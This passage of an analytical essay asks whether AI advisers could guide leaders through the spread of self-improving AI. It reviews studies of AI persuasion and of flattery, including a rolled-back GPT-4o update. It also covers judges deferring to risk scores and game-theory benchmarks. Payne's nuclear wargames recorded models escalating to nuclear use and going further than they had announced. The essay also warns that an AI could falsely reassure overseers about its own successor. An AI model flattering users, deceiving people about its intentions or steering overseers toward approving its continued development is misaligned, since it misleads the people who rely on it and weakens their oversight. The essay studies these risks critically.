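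Persuasion can lead to action as well as changed opinions. In Hackenburg and Wagner's final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. However, a leader who orders the sabotage of a foreign laboratory may be breaking the law and risking much more than someone who makes a small donation.

### Flattery and deference

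A model that learns from its users' approval tends to tell them what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had begun to praise almost anything users said. The company traced this partly to a change that rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Users rated the flattering answers as better and trusted those models more.

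Trust is therefore a poor sign that advice is honest. A chief executive who hopes his company's lead will last may hear from the AI that it will, and may trust the AI more as a result. Flattery could encourage action as well as inaction. A president who believes he must be the one to win the AI race could get an eloquent argument for attacking his rivals. One simple check is for several people to ask the AI the same question while pretending to hold opposite views. If the recommendation changes to match each person's opinion, leaders have very little reason to rely on it.

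Conitzer is more worried that people will defer to AI when they can't check its reasoning. He imagines a judge deciding on bail who sees that an AI has labelled the defendant "high-risk" without much explanation. He argues that if experienced judges tend to defer to such a simple system in work they know well, people would find it very hard to push back against a superhuman AI's claims about an even more capable AI.

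He gives no figures for the judges, and the evidence is less one-sided than he suggests. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding bail. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the judges changed their decisions at first but gradually returned to their old habits. But those judges could draw on years of their own cases, while the first owners of self-improving AI would have no experience of the decision they faced, which makes them more likely to defer to its advice.

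Conitzer worries about false reassurance. People might still approve each step of an RSI process while understanding less and less of it, and let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Herd's hope depends on owners taking the AI's warning seriously, but owners who have learned to accept its judgement would accept its reassurance just as readily. When advising on whether to build a successor, the AI would also be assessing its own work.

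### How models choose in strategic dilemmas

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on 1,535 stories about dangerous situations, each with the structure of a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister has to decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. Another AI wrote the stories from a catalogue of AI risks, and each model usually played against itself. The researchers counted how often the models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff.

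The models did so 61 per cent of the time overall, 47 per cent of the time in Prisoner's Dilemmas, and 77 per cent of the time in Chicken, where the worst outcome occurs when neither side gives way. Models differed widely. In Prisoner's Dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98 per cent, GPT-5.2 scored 59 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2. More capable models didn't consistently do better. Two governments that consulted different models about the same crisis could easily get opposite advice.

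The models' choices also depended on how the situation was presented. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models reached the best joint outcome in Prisoner's Dilemmas and Chicken about 11 percentage points less often. When they gave only the numbers, without a story, the models made the self-interested choice in 91 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemmas. A leader who asks an AI to weigh acting against waiting as a calculation may therefore get more aggressive advice than one who describes the same situation in words.

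A high score doesn't necessarily mean good advice, because the benchmark counts both sides' interests equally. An obedient adviser is supposed to put its owner first, which means recommending betrayal in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. In this respect, the models whose choices most favored the common good in the test are the least like the obedient AI in Herd's scenario.

Models behave more aggressively when they play national leaders in a long crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model led a nuclear-armed superpower. On every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The 30 or so options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at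 once, and a simulated accident occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Deliberate all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Never, but twice by accident |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of moves.

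In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every match against the other models. In games with one, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won three-quarters of its matches. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects. Still, the finding is a concern for Herd's scenario, because a first developer whose rivals are a few months behind has a deadline.

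These games are a better guide to how models play than to how they would advise. The rules produced a winner every time, the models had to act as leaders with risky personalities, and nobody could die. Payne also tested models that were already behind the best of their time, and much stronger ones exist now. Claude models were the most cooperative in Cobben and colleagues' benchmark of short stories, but an earlier Claude model used tactical nuclear weapons most often in Payne's games. A government therefore couldn't safely infer from one kind of test what a model would recommend in another.

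### Forecasts and their limits

Good advice about proliferation also depends on good forecasts. In ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, models and people estimate the probability of future events. The institute scores them by the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, scored 0.081. The institute expected models to catch up in November 2026, give or take a year or so.

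Even if a model matched the superforecasters, its record would come from questions that resolve within months and resemble earlier ones. Nobody has a record of predicting what owners of self-improving AI will do to one another. Payne's games show how a good record can mislead. His models predicted their opponents' moves fairly well in games without a deadline. Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on the ladder of violence, where all-out war counts as 1,000. But as a deadline approached, models that had come to expect restraint from GPT-5.2 kept predicting it until GPT-5.2 destroyed them. In one case, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, then predicted only another threat.

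Leaders make the same mistake when they see a danger and then plan as if it weren't there. Herd hopes that AI will help them avoid this, but some models make this mistake too.

### Advice that prevents action and advice that causes war

A persuasive AI adviser could do great harm by being wrong in either direction. In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to act against a rival, the government should wait if the chance of disaster is 10 per cent and act if it is 20. An AI that moved a president's estimate by ten points would therefore change the decision. Raising the estimate when the true figure was 10 would lead him to start a needless war, and lowering it when the true figure was 20 would talk him out of necessary action.

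Better reasoning doesn't protect against bad information. American intelligence reports in 1964 pointed to the wrong Chinese nuclear plant, Baotou, and a brilliant adviser relying on them could have designed an excellent raid on it. AI might spot such errors, but it would also make plans based on them more convincing.

Training could also bias the advice. Companies train their models not to help with violence or computer crime, and a model trained this way might steer its owner away from sabotage even when sabotage is the least bad option. A military model trained to win wargames might be biased toward sabotage. An owner who knows about the bias can allow for it, but that is hard if the AI argues better than anyone on his staff.

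Governments could reduce these dangers by limiting the AI to arguing at human length and speed. It would then lose much of the advantage that Hackenburg and Wagner measured, and officials would have time to check its claims. Governments could also ask a second AI to make the opposite case. Both measures take time, so a first developer that believes it has only weeks may not want to use them.

### Advice that rivals could both trust

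A moratorium needs several governments to accept the danger, so AI advice would have to convince more than the AI's owner. If an American AI advised China to stop its AI programme, Chinese leaders would suspect that it was serving American interests, and they would be right if it were intent-aligned. Anyone other than the owner has less reason to believe an AI the more reliably it obeys its owner.

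Cobben and colleagues told six models that a neutral mediator was giving each side private recommendations, and the rate of best joint outcomes rose by 31 percentage points, from 62 per cent. No other measure they tried worked as well, and some backfired in the game of Chicken. Without any measure, both sides refused to give way in 6 per cent of games. This rose to 26 per cent with non-binding messages and 38 per cent with contracts, because models that heard the other side would give way often pressed on. But the experimenters simply told the models that the mediator was trustworthy, so the study shows the effect of trust but not how governments could create it.

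Salib suggests that AIs could show one another their code, or that identical copies could predict each other's behaviour. He acknowledges that the code might be too hard to understand, and this is true of current models, whose goals can't be read from their weights. Two governments could still run the same model on their own computers, confirm that the files are identical, and compare the answers. This would stop either side from secretly altering its copy, but it wouldn't expose a bias that the developer had built in from the start. If the model were the best one in existence, sharing it would also be the proliferation that the advice was meant to prevent. An open-weight model that both sides already have would avoid that problem, but it would give weaker strategic advice.

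Each government could instead consult its own model. If American and Chinese models independently reached the same conclusion, that would be better evidence than either answer alone. But if Chinese developers have trained their models on Claude's answers, the models may share Claude's mistakes, and their independence is doubtful. Advice would be more convincing if it went against the interests of the model's owner, so China would have more reason to listen if the United States published its own model's recommendation that America admit inspectors first, and then followed it.

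A record of honesty on small matters wouldn't settle the question. In Payne's games, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, which built trust. But once a game turned nuclear, Claude usually went further than it had announced.

The safest advice to share is advice people can check without trusting its source. For example, an AI could draft the terms of a pause and a plan for inspecting data centres. Each government could then have its own AI and engineers look for loopholes and test whether inspectors would miss a hidden training run. Rival governments could not test in the same way whether the spread of self-improving AI would end in an attack, so they would still have to rely on judgement about that.
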